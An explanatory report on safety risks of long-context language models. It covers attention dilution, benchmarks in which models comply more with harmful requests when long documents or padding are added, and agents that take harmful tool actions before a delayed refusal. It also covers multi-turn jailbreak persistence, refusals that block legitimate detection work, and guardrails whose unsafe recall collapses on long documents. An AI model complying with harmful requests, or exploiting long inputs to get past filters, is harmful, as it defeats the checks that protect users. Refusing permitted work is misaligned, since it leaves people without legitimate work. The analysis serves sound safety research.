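# Security risks of long-context language models in deployment: privacy, harmful content and social effects

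## What is a context window, and why can its length change a model's behaviour?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Its context window is the most text it can take into account at each step. Early models could fit a few pages, while the leading models of late 2026 can fit about eight ordinary novels. Companies use these newer models to read case files, hold conversations that run for months and carry out software projects that take days.

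Length on that scale raises security and safety problems that short exchanges do not. A model might follow a harmful instruction that it would otherwise decline. It might miss offensive material deep in a long document, or produce some itself. It might gradually stop responding in the manner its operator asked for, reveal private data that someone put in its input weeks earlier, or slowly harm a person who talks to it every day. These concerns all assume that a model behaves differently when it has more text in its input, and whether that is plausible depends on how the model works.

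### What fills the window

Models read and write in tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. A token can be a single character or a whole common word, and long words are split into several tokens. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. A million tokens is then 600,000 to 800,000 words, or roughly 1,500 A4 pages by the estimate in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*.

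The context is everything the model processes when it produces an answer, and the context window is the maximum size of the context. When a model with a million-token window answers a one-line question, its context is short, and none of the risks of long contexts arise.

Two organisations usually influence what the context contains. The provider develops the model, and the deployer uses it in a product or inside an organisation. The deployer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions at the start of the context, such as to answer only questions about its insurance policies and never to give medical advice. The turns follow, each consisting of one user message and the model's reply. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows*, descriptions of the tools the model can call, the results of those calls, images, documents, and the reasoning the model writes before it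 answers also count towards the limit. Each reply becomes part of the next turn's input, so the context grows even if the user types very little. Many products also have persistent memory, which stores facts about a user between sessions and adds them to later contexts.

If a deployer's system prompt is 800 tokens long and a customer opens with a 200-token question, the system prompt makes up 80% of the context. If the customer then uploads a 300-page contract of about 200,000 tokens, the same system prompt makes up 0.4%. The model receives all of this text as one sequence. Markers in the text identify the system prompt and the contract, but the model gives the system prompt greater authority only because it was trained to.

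### From two thousand tokens to a million

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had a window of about 2,000 tokens. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) traces the growth from there to the 2 million tokens of xAI's Grok 4 Fast, and credits better ways of encoding a token's position and of computing attention. Some advertised windows are even longer, and *Long Context, Less Focus* (Gu, 2026) lists Meta's Llama 4 Scout at about ten million tokens.

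The strongest models, though, have settled on windows of about one million tokens. In mid-November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon takes 1,048,576 tokens, according to the website AI Toolbox. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a window of one million tokens for Fable 5.1, the immediate predecessor of Fable 5.2.

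These are the limits of the models, and a product may offer less. AI Toolbox reports that a user of the Gemini app without a paid plan gets 32,000 tokens, about a thirtieth of what the model can take. Claude Fable 5 has a million-token window for developers but 500,000 in paid chat, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. The difference has surprised some users. Android Authority reported complaints that Gemini was forgetting the earlier parts of conversations, while some users noted that Google's AI Studio, a tool for developers, provided the full window. Assessing a product's risks therefore requires knowing the product's window as well as the model's.

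### How much of the window works

A model may accept a million tokens without being able to use them all reliably. OpenAI's MRCR benchmark tests this by placing several near-identical requests in a long artificial conversation and requiring the model to reproduce the reply to one of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in the version with eight such requests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, scored 91.5% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens but 73.8% on inputs of 512,000 to a million, which still fit in its context window. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% and 96.3% on the same two ranges, so the gap between advertised and usable length is shrinking quickly on this kind of task.

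Gu tested a task that is harder than finding a passage in a long input and closer to what an assistant does in practice. In each item, the model receives a long background text about an invented user and a vague request, then chooses which of five responses suits that user best. The four wrong responses each have a single flaw, such as a missing requirement or an invented detail. Gemini 3 Flash, which has a window of about a million tokens, chose correctly 79% of the time at 1,000 tokens and 58% at 128,000, an eighth of the way into its window. GPT-5.2 fell from 66% to 49%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 70% to 52%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 8% at the limit of its 128,000-token window. Random guessing would score 20%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

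Claude Haiku 4.5 did better at 64,000 tokens than at 32,000, so the decline is not quite monotonic, although Gu describes it that way. The benchmark has only 156 instances at each length from 64,000 tokens upwards, so differences of a few points mean little, but drops of 17 to 21 points are too large for the small sample to explain. The models are all at least a generation old, and the retrieval scores suggest that their successors would do better, though inferring what a person wants from scattered hints is harder than copying a passage.

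Providers acknowledge the general pattern. Anthropic calls it "context rot" and advises developers to select carefully what they put in the window. By contrast, Google Cloud's *Long context* says the default starting point is now to put all of the tokens in.

### Attention dilution

Extra text can make a model's output worse even when the relevant passage is still there, largely because of attention, the mechanism by which one token influences another. Each layer of a model contains many attention heads, small units that work in parallel. To help compute the next token, a head scores every token so far for relevance, converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%, and blends information from the tokens in proportion to their shares. The conversion, called softmax, raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Because the shares must add up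 to 100%, every additional token takes a little from the others. Attention dilution is the fall in a relevant passage's share as other text is added.

Suppose one token matters and its score is 8 points above those of the other *n* − 1 tokens, which all score the same. Its share is

*e*⁸ / (*e*⁸ + *n* − 1), where *e*⁸ is about 2,981.

| Tokens in the context (*n*) | Share of the relevant token, 8 points ahead | Lead it would need to keep a 75% share |
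|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 23% | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 2.9% | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 14.9 |

When the context is 1,000 tokens long, the attention head's output comes mostly from relevant text, but at a million tokens, 99.7% of it comes from irrelevant text, even though each irrelevant token contributes very little.

Gu proves a more general version. Gu assumes that the number of relevant tokens is fixed, that their scores come from one probability distribution and the scores of all other tokens from another, that neither distribution changes with length, and that the average of *e* to the power of the score is finite for both. Then the combined share of the relevant tokens shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, even if they score higher on average, because they contribute a roughly constant amount to the total while the contribution of the other tokens grows by about the same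 amount with each new token. Gu also points out that later irrelevant text cannot dilute a token's attention, because a token can attend only to tokens before it. In practice this protects the model's processing of an early instruction but not its answer, which comes last.

The theorem's assumptions are too narrow to support Gu's conclusion that this kind of attention has a fundamental limitation. As the right-hand column of the table shows, a head can escape the limitation if its lead grows by only 2.3 points with each tenfold increase in length. Nothing prevents training from producing heads that sharpen in this way, which would violate the assumption that the scores have the same distribution at every length. The theorem also concerns a single head, whereas a real model has many across many layers. If one of them attends strongly to the right passage, later layers can use what it found.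 GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.3% near a million tokens would be hard to explain if its attention behaved like the toy model.

The toy example can also understate the problem. It treats every other token as equally irrelevant, whereas real documents contain passages that resemble the right one. If ten other tokens in the 1,000-token context score as high as the relevant one, its share drops from 75% to about 9%, even though the context length hasn't changed. A contract with eleven similar indemnity clauses may well be harder for a model than a much longer novel. Dilution is therefore best understood as a pressure that grows with both length and the number of similar passages, and models differ in how well they withstand it.

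### Distance, examples and training

Dilution would occur wherever the extra text stood, but position can matter separately. A system prompt sits at the start of the context and the model writes its answer at the end, so any text added between them pushes them further apart. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that common attention designs may handle very distant tokens less well because training rarely contains links across such gaps. Researchers can test this conjecture by keeping the total length the same, moving the filler from between the instruction and the answer to before the instruction, and checking whether performance recovers. If dilution were the only cause, it should not recover.

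A long context can also affect behaviour through in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples in its context without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. A model shown twenty product descriptions in a house style will write the twenty-first to match. A long window has room for many more examples, which is one of its main attractions. But a model can also pick up patterns that nobody meant as examples, including patterns in its own earlier replies. If the first forty replies in a conversation were flippant, the context contains forty examples of flippancy and one system prompt asking for a formal tone. Unlike dilution, this problem comes from the added text strengthening a new signal, so the content of that text should matter a great deal, and a long context full of good conduct might even help.

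The last cause is safety training. After the main training, in which a model learns to continue all kinds of text, providers train it further on sample requests and good responses. This teaches it, among other things, to refuse, or decline, some requests. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. If most of the samples are short, a harmful request accompanied by 100,000 tokens of other material is unlike the requests the model learned to refuse. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that training focused on short sequences may be one reason models fall short of their advertised windows, and they observe that earlier safety evaluations also used short prompts. Providers seldom publish the lengths of their safety training data, so outsiders can only infer this cause from models' behaviour. Short training samples also don't determine how a model will err. On unfamiliar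 input, it might refuse less or refuse harmless requests, and two models trained differently could err in opposite directions.

Many deployed systems supplement the model's own refusals with a guardrail, a separate classifier that labels inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. Claude Fable 5 comes with classifiers that can decline requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. For Fable 5.2, the classifiers automatically send many flagged queries on cybersecurity and biology to less capable models, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains. A guardrail offers a second chance to catch a failure, but it is often a language model with its own context window and attention, and researchers have measured dilution in guardrails too.

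### Documents, conversations and agent sessions

The term "long context" covers several situations that are often treated as one. A long document, a conversation of many turns and a long agent session can all reach 200,000 tokens, but they contain different text by different authors, and the causes above matter to different degrees in each.

A long document, such as a merger data room, a patient's file or a year of emails, is given to the model all at once, and there may be only one question and one answer. Someone other than the user usually wrote the text, and often nobody has read all of it, which is why the user wants a model to do so. Dilution and distance are the main suspected causes of changes in the model's behaviour here. The model may miss a hateful passage on page 900. Its summary may include details that don't belong there about people who have never heard of the system. If the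 request itself is harmful, the surrounding text may affect whether the model refuses.

A conversation with many turns may fill little of the context window: a hundred turns at 300 tokens each make 30,000 tokens, 3% of a million-token window. But it builds up a shared history, half of it written by the model, which gives in-context learning more material. These conversations carry the risk of persona drift, a change during a session away from the manner and conduct the model was trained or instructed to keep. They are also where users are most exposed. Someone who has confided in a system for weeks may come to depend on it or take its agreement for confirmation. They will also have told it a great deal, and persistent memory may carry some of that into conversations about something else. A test that pastes in one enormous document would not detect any of these problems.

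An agent is a model that works in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, reads the result into its context, and makes the next call. The user may write one message at the start and nothing more for hours. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 can run loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents. Most of the context in such a session consists of tool results, including web pages and files that nobody has vetted, and often no person is reading along. Harmful instructions matter most here because an agent can act on them by sending a message or deleting a file, while a chatbot would only produce text. Private data is also at greater risk because an agent with access to a mailbox can usually send email from it.

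An agent's session can also grow longer than the model's context window. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as staying focused across "millions of tokens", more than the model can hold at one time. Developers usually handle this with compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a session with a summary so that the session can continue. Compaction can begin well before the window is full. Anthropic says that in Cowork, its product for office tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 compacts at 500,000 tokens, although its window is a million. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details, such as why an attempted fix failed. Its coding tool, Codex, now lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows. A summary can also omit a user's instruction, such as one in the third message that the agent must not contact the client. Under dilution, that instruction still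 gets a small share of the model's attention. If the summary omits it, and the agent has neither a note of it nor a reason to search for it, the agent can no longer take it into account.

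## Do models follow harmful instructions more often when the input is long?

Some models do, but the effect is smaller and less consistent than the first published results suggested. An early benchmark found that models became far less safe when a long document accompanied a request. Part of that drop came from how the researchers scored responses, and part came from the documents' subject matter, which would also affect results with short inputs. A later study of agents found that as inputs grew longer, one model refused more often and another refused less often, while both became much worse at completing any task, harmful or harmless.

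### Requests with a document attached

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,543 test cases, each pairing a short instruction with text from the web. Annotators chose a keyword such as fraud or age bias, found documents about it and wrote three instructions that might draw an unsafe answer. The researchers kept the one that seemed most likely to do so. The documents average 5,424 words, or about 7,000 to 9,000 tokens, which is less than 1% of a million-token window. The cases cover seven kinds of harm, including toxic content, illegal activities and privacy violations, and six kinds of task, such as answering questions, summarising and rewriting.

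Three copies of GPT-4o mini graded the answers. One listed the risks in the instruction, another summarised the document, and the third used both to label the answer safe or unsafe. The labels were correct for 92% of the 500 test samples that the researchers built by hand.

Of the 16 models Lu and colleagues tested, only Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave safe answers in more than 55% of cases. All 16 scored higher when given the instruction without the document. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score fell from 89.9% without documents to 77.7% with them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, fell from 74.2% to 13.4%, and from second to seventh among the eight open models. Lu and colleagues conclude that a good score on short requests poorly predicts safety on long ones.

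These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and several generations have replaced them, so the scores are out of date. The reasons for the fall are still worth understanding because a test of a current model could have the same problems.

### How much of the fall comes from the scoring

Each model answered every case twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after. A case counted as safe only if both answers were safe, whereas the instruction-only score required just one safe answer. A model that behaved the same with and without a document could therefore still appear less safe with one.

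Suppose a model answers safely 80% of the time, whatever the input, and a case with documents counts as safe only if the model answers safely in both orderings. If its unsafe answers fall on the same cases in both orderings, it scores 80% with documents. If unsafe answers in one ordering are independent of those in the other, it scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, which is 16 points lower even though the model answers safely just as often.

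The main results give only the combined score, but this is enough to put rough limits on the real change. If the two orderings are equally safe and their errors are independent, the safety rate for a single ordering is the square root of the combined score. If the errors overlap completely, the rate equals the combined score. Some cases are harder than others, so the errors probably overlap in part and the true rate lies between these two values.

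| Model | Instruction only | Safe in both orderings | Single ordering, if errors are independent | Range for the real fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 88.1% | 2 to 12 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.3% | 48.3% | 69.5% | 15 to 36 points |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 63.6% | 10 to 33 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 36.6% | 38 to 61 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 44.7% | 20.1% | 44.8% | 0 to 25 points |

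The scoring could explain the whole drop for Mixtral, an open model from Mistral AI. Claude 3.5 Haiku may have lost only about two points, which is too little to trust when the grader is wrong 8% of the time. The grader also skipped its summarising step when there was no document, so the two conditions were not graded in the same way.

Llama 3.1 8B shows a real fall even on the most favourable assumption, which is that it never gave two unsafe answers to the same case. Its average over the two orderings would then be 13.4% plus half of the remaining 86.6%, or 56.7%, which is 17 points below its score on the bare instructions. The same calculation shows at least some real fall in ten of the 16 models, provided that the grader's labels are right.

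Lu and colleagues defend the strict metric by arguing that a secure model should respond safely wherever the instruction appears. That standard is reasonable, but scores based on it cannot be compared fairly with a score that requires only one safe answer. Reporting a separate score for each ordering would have avoided the problem.

### Length or subject matter?

Removing the document shortens the input, but it also takes away the material that many of the instructions ask the model to use. A model with nothing to summarise or rewrite may produce something harmless for that reason alone. The averages across models are consistent with this. With documents, models responded safely 46.3% of the time when answering questions, but less than 30% of the time when writing new text, brainstorming, summarising or rewriting.

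Lu and colleagues ran two further experiments to find the cause of their results. In one, they tested four models on 400 cases, giving them the instruction alone, with random words, with an unrelated document and with the original document. The last three inputs were the same length. All four models were least safe with the original document, so length alone can't explain the results. Random words and unrelated documents had similar effects to each other.

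In the other experiment, Lu and colleagues took 200 cases with documents of more than 8,000 words and cut the documents to various lengths, keeping the paragraphs most relevant to the safety topic. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe once 500 words were included, then barely changed as the text grew, while the Llama models kept getting worse. For the GPT-4o models, the experiment therefore mostly measured the effect of about a page of relevant text, which is hardly a long context. Length does seem to matter for the Llama models, but the longer documents also contained more relevant paragraphs, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of relevant content.

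Length can also matter indirectly, because of what a long input can contain. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2024 that many examples of a behaviour in the input make a model more likely to continue it. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that most models refuse harmful aims far more reliably when the aims are explicit than when the models must infer them, and that the gap often widens as the input grows. A model that passes a test of openly harmful requests may therefore do worse when the harm is implicit.

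### Missing the harm, or seeing it and complying

A model can give an unsafe answer to a long input because it failed to recognize the harmful material, or because it recognized the material and complied anyway. The two failures call for different remedies, but the label "unsafe" covers both. *LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a separate project from the first one of that name, introduces a benchmark, LongSafetyBench, that distinguishes between them.

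LongSafetyBench has about 1,000 multiple-choice questions with an average length of 41,900 tokens, roughly five times that of the first benchmark. Each question typically has four options, which represent misunderstanding the task, missing the relevant information, recognising the danger but responding unsafely, and recognising the danger and responding safely. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generally did better than open models with no special training for the purpose.

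Lu and colleagues object that multiple-choice questions cannot fully assess the safety of what a model writes. This is a fair objection, because a model can pick the safe option from a list and still write something unsafe when it answers in its own words. Another weakness of the test is that Huang and colleagues cut any input of more than 32,000 tokens to that length by removing text from the middle. Where only a short passage was harmful, the cut may have removed the passage that the question was about.

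The project's most useful result is that training on safe answers to long inputs improved safety on long inputs more than training on the same questions and answers with the long contexts removed. Huang and colleagues tested this on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and mixed the shortened samples with ordinary long-document data unrelated to safety. The result supports the suspicion that safety training on short samples carries over only partly to long inputs, at least in small models. Half of the benchmark's ten tasks also appeared in the training data, which inflates the trained models' scores, but Huang and colleagues report improvement on the other half too.

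### Agents with padded inputs

In both benchmarks, the long text was usually related to the harmful request. To study length more directly, Hadeliya and colleagues took tasks that agents could complete with short inputs and added padding (text that contributes nothing to the task).

The tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that require several calls to simulated tools, together with harmless counterparts. Hadeliya and colleagues chose the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to use first, so that the agents' failures would result from the padding rather than the difficulty of the task. They measured the refusal rate and a harm score from 0 to 1, which rises with each part of a harmful task that the agent completes.

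The padding was 1,000 to 200,000 tokens long and was placed either before or after the task description. It consisted of random tokens, passages of fiction, encyclopaedia and textbook passages on related subjects, or descriptions of other tasks. The main results are for random tokens placed after the task description, and they differ greatly between the four models.

| Model | Context window | Refusal of harmful tasks as padding grew | Performance on harmless tasks |
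|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to nearly 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% (see below) | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the limit of the window | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tried |

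Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate with 200,000 tokens of padding is uncertain because the study reports it inconsistently. The abstract gives about 10%, while the body describes it as half the original 80%, which would be 40%. Either figure is a large drop.

The trend is not always steady, even within one model. GPT-4.1-nano refused less at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, although its ability to do the tasks kept declining. Hadeliya and colleagues ran each task at least three times, but AgentHarm's public test set has only 44 distinct tasks, so each one accounts for more than two percentage points of the overall result. They also report differences between eight categories of harm, but these mean little because each category has only five or six tasks.

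Hadeliya and colleagues compared padding positions in two models, GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast. Both performed better on harmful tasks when the padding came before the task description than when it came between the description and the agent's work. This fits their conjecture that models handle distant text less well, and attention dilution alone would not explain the difference.

The kind of padding also mattered, at least for GPT-4.1-nano. The amount of harmful work it completed was highest when the padding was fiction, followed by related articles, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks. The first benchmark had found models least safe with related documents, but it used a different kind of related text. Its documents were often the material that the model had to work on, whereas Hadeliya and colleagues chose text that would neither help with the task nor prompt a refusal.

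### Why fewer refusals need not mean more harm

A harmful task succeeds only if the agent attempts it and is able to carry it out. Roughly, then,

harm done = (1 − refusal rate) × share of the task completed when the agent does not refuse.

With no padding, Grok 4 Fast attempted about 20% of the harmful tasks. At 200,000 tokens it attempted 60% or 90%, depending on which of two conflicting figures is right. The extra attempts would have produced almost no harm, because at that length the agent could not complete even the harmless tasks. If it could still complete tasks, the increase would be a serious loss of safety.

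With longer inputs, GPT-4.1-nano attempted about 60% of harmful tasks, down from about 95%, and its performance on harmless tasks halved. The drop in attempts alone would reduce performance on harmful tasks to 0.63 of its original level. Halving that gives 0.32, close to the threefold fall that Hadeliya and colleagues report. This rough calculation suggests that lost ability contributed more to the fall than extra refusals did.

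The extra refusals may not have been a sign of safety either, because Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them. An agent that has lost track of its task might reply that it cannot help, and the language model used as a judge could well count that reply as a refusal. Refusal counts also depend on which judge is used. For GPT-5, they had to switch to a stronger judge because GPT-4.1-nano missed refusals in which the agent offered a harmless alternative.

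DeepSeek-V3.1 is the worrying case, although the effect was small. As the padding grew from zero to 50,000 tokens, the model stayed capable, but its refusals dipped slightly and its harm score rose. We would expect this if long inputs weaken a model's refusals more than its ability. Newer models are far better at using long inputs, so fewer and fewer harmful requests will fail because the model is incapable of carrying them out. If a successor to Grok 4 Fast regained its ability at 200,000 tokens but still refused less than it did on short inputs, it would do more harm with the long input. Refusal rates and harm scores therefore need to be reported with a measure of ability at the same input length.

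These findings may not hold in real deployments. Random tokens are unlike the code and tool results that fill an agent's context. Hadeliya and colleagues also used the models through commercial services that may apply their own safety filters, so they could not always tell whether the model or a filter had refused.

### Refusals that come too late

A refusal rate also leaves out when the refusal happened. In a chat, a refusal normally means the user gets nothing, but an agent may search for information, open files and contact other services before it refuses. Hadeliya and colleagues call a refusal delayed if the agent made at least one tool call first. They suggest this happens because the early steps of a harmful task can look innocent. For instance, an agent might run the searches for a disinformation campaign and refuse only when it has to post the results.

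Delayed refusals were a small share of all refusals, but the share grew with input length, especially for Grok 4 Fast. Hadeliya and colleagues take this as a sign that long contexts may weaken a model's ability to recognise harm at the outset. A simpler possibility is that immediate refusals became rarer while delayed ones stayed the same, which would raise the delayed share even if the agent did not start harmful work more often before refusing. The number of delayed refusals per 100 tasks would be a better guide than their share.

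A delay may matter little if the agent's first tool calls only read public web pages, but if they copy a customer database or send an email, the damage is done before the agent refuses. Some delays are reasonable, since an agent may have to look at the files before it can tell that a task is harmful. That justification is weaker in this study, because its AgentHarm tasks came with detailed instructions from the start. A deployer who sees only the final message would count all of these delayed refusals as successful.

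### What providers report about current models

Independent studies usually trail the leading models by a generation or more, so the providers' own tests are the obvious source of newer evidence. Providers publish the results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety released with the model. These cards include a good deal about multi-turn conversations but much less about long inputs themselves.

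OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as significantly more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol to attempts to get around its refusals, including over longer agent sessions. Astra also did better than earlier models against simulated attackers who adapt over several turns. Its results improved on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent. This is encouraging because models refuse harmful requests much less reliably when they have to infer the user's aim. For agents, OpenAI scores the actions as well as the final reply, so harmful actions count even if the agent later refuses. But the chapters on harmful requests and robustness do not break the results down by input length, so they cannot show whether Astra refuses as reliably at 900,000 tokens as at 900.

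Anthropic makes a similar division in its cards. The section on harmful requests in one 2026 card has separate headings for single-turn and multi-turn tests, but none for long inputs. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 behaved similarly to the previous version, Opus 4.8, in multi-turn conversations, but that its replies were longer and more detailed than desirable in some sensitive contexts.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models that at first refused harmful requests became substantially more likely to comply when a hostile user persisted, although the study does not establish that the accumulated context was the only cause. A conversation with many turns can also be short, so good results on multi-turn tests are weak evidence that a model will refuse a harmful request that arrives with a 300-page contract, or one that an agent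 encounters after a day of reading tool results.

Results from one kind of safety test do not reliably predict results from another, so performance on very long inputs needs its own test. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but it did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in multi-turn tests.

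## Do long inputs lead to offensive output, and do filters catch it?

Models often reproduce offensive material that a user gives them, though there is little evidence that length alone makes this more likely. There is stronger evidence that length weakens filters. Many guardrails that catch a hateful passage on its own miss it inside a long document. If an organisation uses a model to summarise years of customer emails, for example, the guardrail that checks the emails could miss abuse in one of them among so much harmless text, and the summary could repeat it.

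### Offensive material in the source

A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may still translate or summarise a harmful document, because the request itself is harmless. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on this in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. They used an uncensored model to write 1,357 short texts in ten categories, including hate, harassment, sexual content and graphic violence. They then had each model perform nine ordinary tasks on every text and used OpenAI's moderation filter to check whether the replies were harmful.

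On average, the filter judged 51% of translations harmful, 40% of summaries, 33% of stories based on the text and 32% of polished versions. When the model took only the topic from the text and wrote something new, the figure was 7%. Newer models were not reliably safer. Across all tasks, GPT-5.2 gave harmful replies 36% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 39%, compared with 22% for the much older GPT-4 Turbo and 4% for Llama 3 8B. Models handled hateful texts best, giving a harmful reply in about one of the nine tasks, compared with nearly five for graphically violent texts.

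Whether such a reply is a failure depends on the task. Chu and colleagues compare the models to professional translators, whose code of ethics requires them to refuse material that could harm the public. But a court or a historian may need a faithful translation of a hateful text, and a softened one would mislead them. A summary, however, can report that a letter contains racist abuse without repeating it. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) treats any hateful language in a summary as an error.

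Refusals can also block legitimate work. In *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* (2025), a model declined to explain a hateful meme for a project training a detector of such memes. In *LLM in the Loop* (2025), models refused to rewrite some toxic texts even though the purpose was to remove the toxicity. The 51% figure for translation therefore overstates how often the models did something wrong, while the 40% figure for summaries is harder to excuse.

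The texts averaged only 311 tokens, so these results apply to short sources. In a smaller test on hateful texts and six older models, Chu and colleagues varied the input's length and the share of it that was hateful. Lengthening the input by repeating the same passage made little difference to most models, although Llama 3's rate of harmful translations rose by up to 21 percentage points near the limit of its context window. The hateful share mattered more. Four of the six models produced harmful translations 29 to 49 percentage points more often when a tenth of a 1,000-token input was hateful than when all of it was. Perhaps models are more likely to refuse an input that is entirely hateful. If so, long documents are a concern mainly because the offensive part is usually a small share of the text.

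The models could often recognise the hateful content when asked. When they were instructed to check the text for safety before translating it, harmful replies fell below 5% in five of the six models.

### Copying the user's tone

Offensive output can also come from the conversation itself, particularly in role-play. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected 182,707 public threads involving xAI's chatbot Grok from the social network X between March and early October 2025. An automatic classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies as toxic, or 0.09%. Three annotators read all of them and found two common patterns: users had asked Grok to play a character, or they had sworn at Grok and it had answered in kind. The classifier found obscenity and insults but no threats or attacks on people's identity.

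Migliarini and colleagues call the rate a lower bound, because X may have removed the worst replies before they collected the data. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) also examined a subset of toxic outputs and found that replies often had the same kind of toxicity as their prompts.

The threads in *@GrokSet* average six posts, so the rate may not hold for a role-play that lasts for hours. In-context learning gives some reason to expect a higher rate there, because the model may imitate the profane replies that accumulate in its context. Lu and colleagues included toxic and biased content in their benchmark of requests with documents, but the scoring problems described earlier affect those results too.

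### Finding offensive sentences in a long list

A model must recognise offensive material before it can leave it out or warn about it. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested how well three small open models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) recognise such material. They mixed harmless sentences from social media posts and Wikipedia comments with toxic, offensive or hateful ones, numbered all the sentences, and asked each model for the numbers of the harmful ones.

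The inputs ranged from 600 to 6,000 tokens, or about 20 to 200 sentences. A 6,000-token input fills about nine pages, less than 1% of a million-token window. Qwen2.5 and Mistral also received some inputs of 15,000 and 30,000 tokens, and the patterns were similar.

When the models were given one sentence at a time, they flagged far too many sentences. Llama 3 caught 98% of toxic comments but flagged 37% of all comments, when only 11% were toxic. When given a long list, it flagged roughly the right number of sentences but often chose the wrong ones.

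To test dilution, Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones. Recall, the share of harmful sentences that the model found, fell, and so did precision, the share of its flags that were correct. The fall in precision is partly arithmetic. A model that always catches 90% of harmful sentences and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones has a precision of 90% on a list with 50 of each, but 75% on a list with 50 harmful and 150 harmless sentences. The fall in recall can't be explained this way, so it is better evidence of dilution.

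The proportion of harmful sentences had a similar effect. Recall and precision both improved as it rose from 5% to 50%, though the models best balanced finding harmful sentences with leaving harmless ones unflagged when it was about 25%.

The position of the harmful sentences also mattered. In lists of 1,500 tokens, the models generally did best when these sentences were in the first third and worst when they were in the last, although Mistral did slightly better with the middle third on two of the three datasets. This fits poorly with Hadeliya and colleagues' conjecture that models handle distant text less well, because the last third is closest to the answer.

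Explicit abuse was easier to detect than implicit abuse. Even when given one sentence at a time, Qwen2.5 flagged 87% of explicitly offensive sentences but only 59% of implicitly offensive ones.

These lists are an artificial test. In a real discussion, the surrounding posts might show that a mild-looking remark is an insult or that a shocking one is a quotation. But the random mixture let the researchers change one factor at a time.

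### Guardrails on documents of up to 32,000 words

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) ran a larger test of guardrails in *LongGuard*. They took short texts already labelled safe or unsafe from 17 benchmarks, covering many kinds of harm besides offensive language, and placed each one in harmless Wikipedia text to make documents of 256 to 32,768 words. The longest would be roughly 41,000 to 55,000 tokens, only about a twentieth of a million-token window.

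The study reports results for 15 guardrails based on 13 models, two of which appear with both a strict and a loose setting. Between the shortest and longest documents, mean unsafe recall (the share of unsafe items that a guardrail correctly flags) fell by 50 points. Mean safe recall (the share of harmless items that it correctly lets through) rose by only 1.3 points. A deployer who heard only from users whose harmless text had been blocked would probably not notice the drop in unsafe recall.

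| Guardrail | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 4,096 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Safe recall, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 79.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 77.8% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 98.3% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 56.9% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

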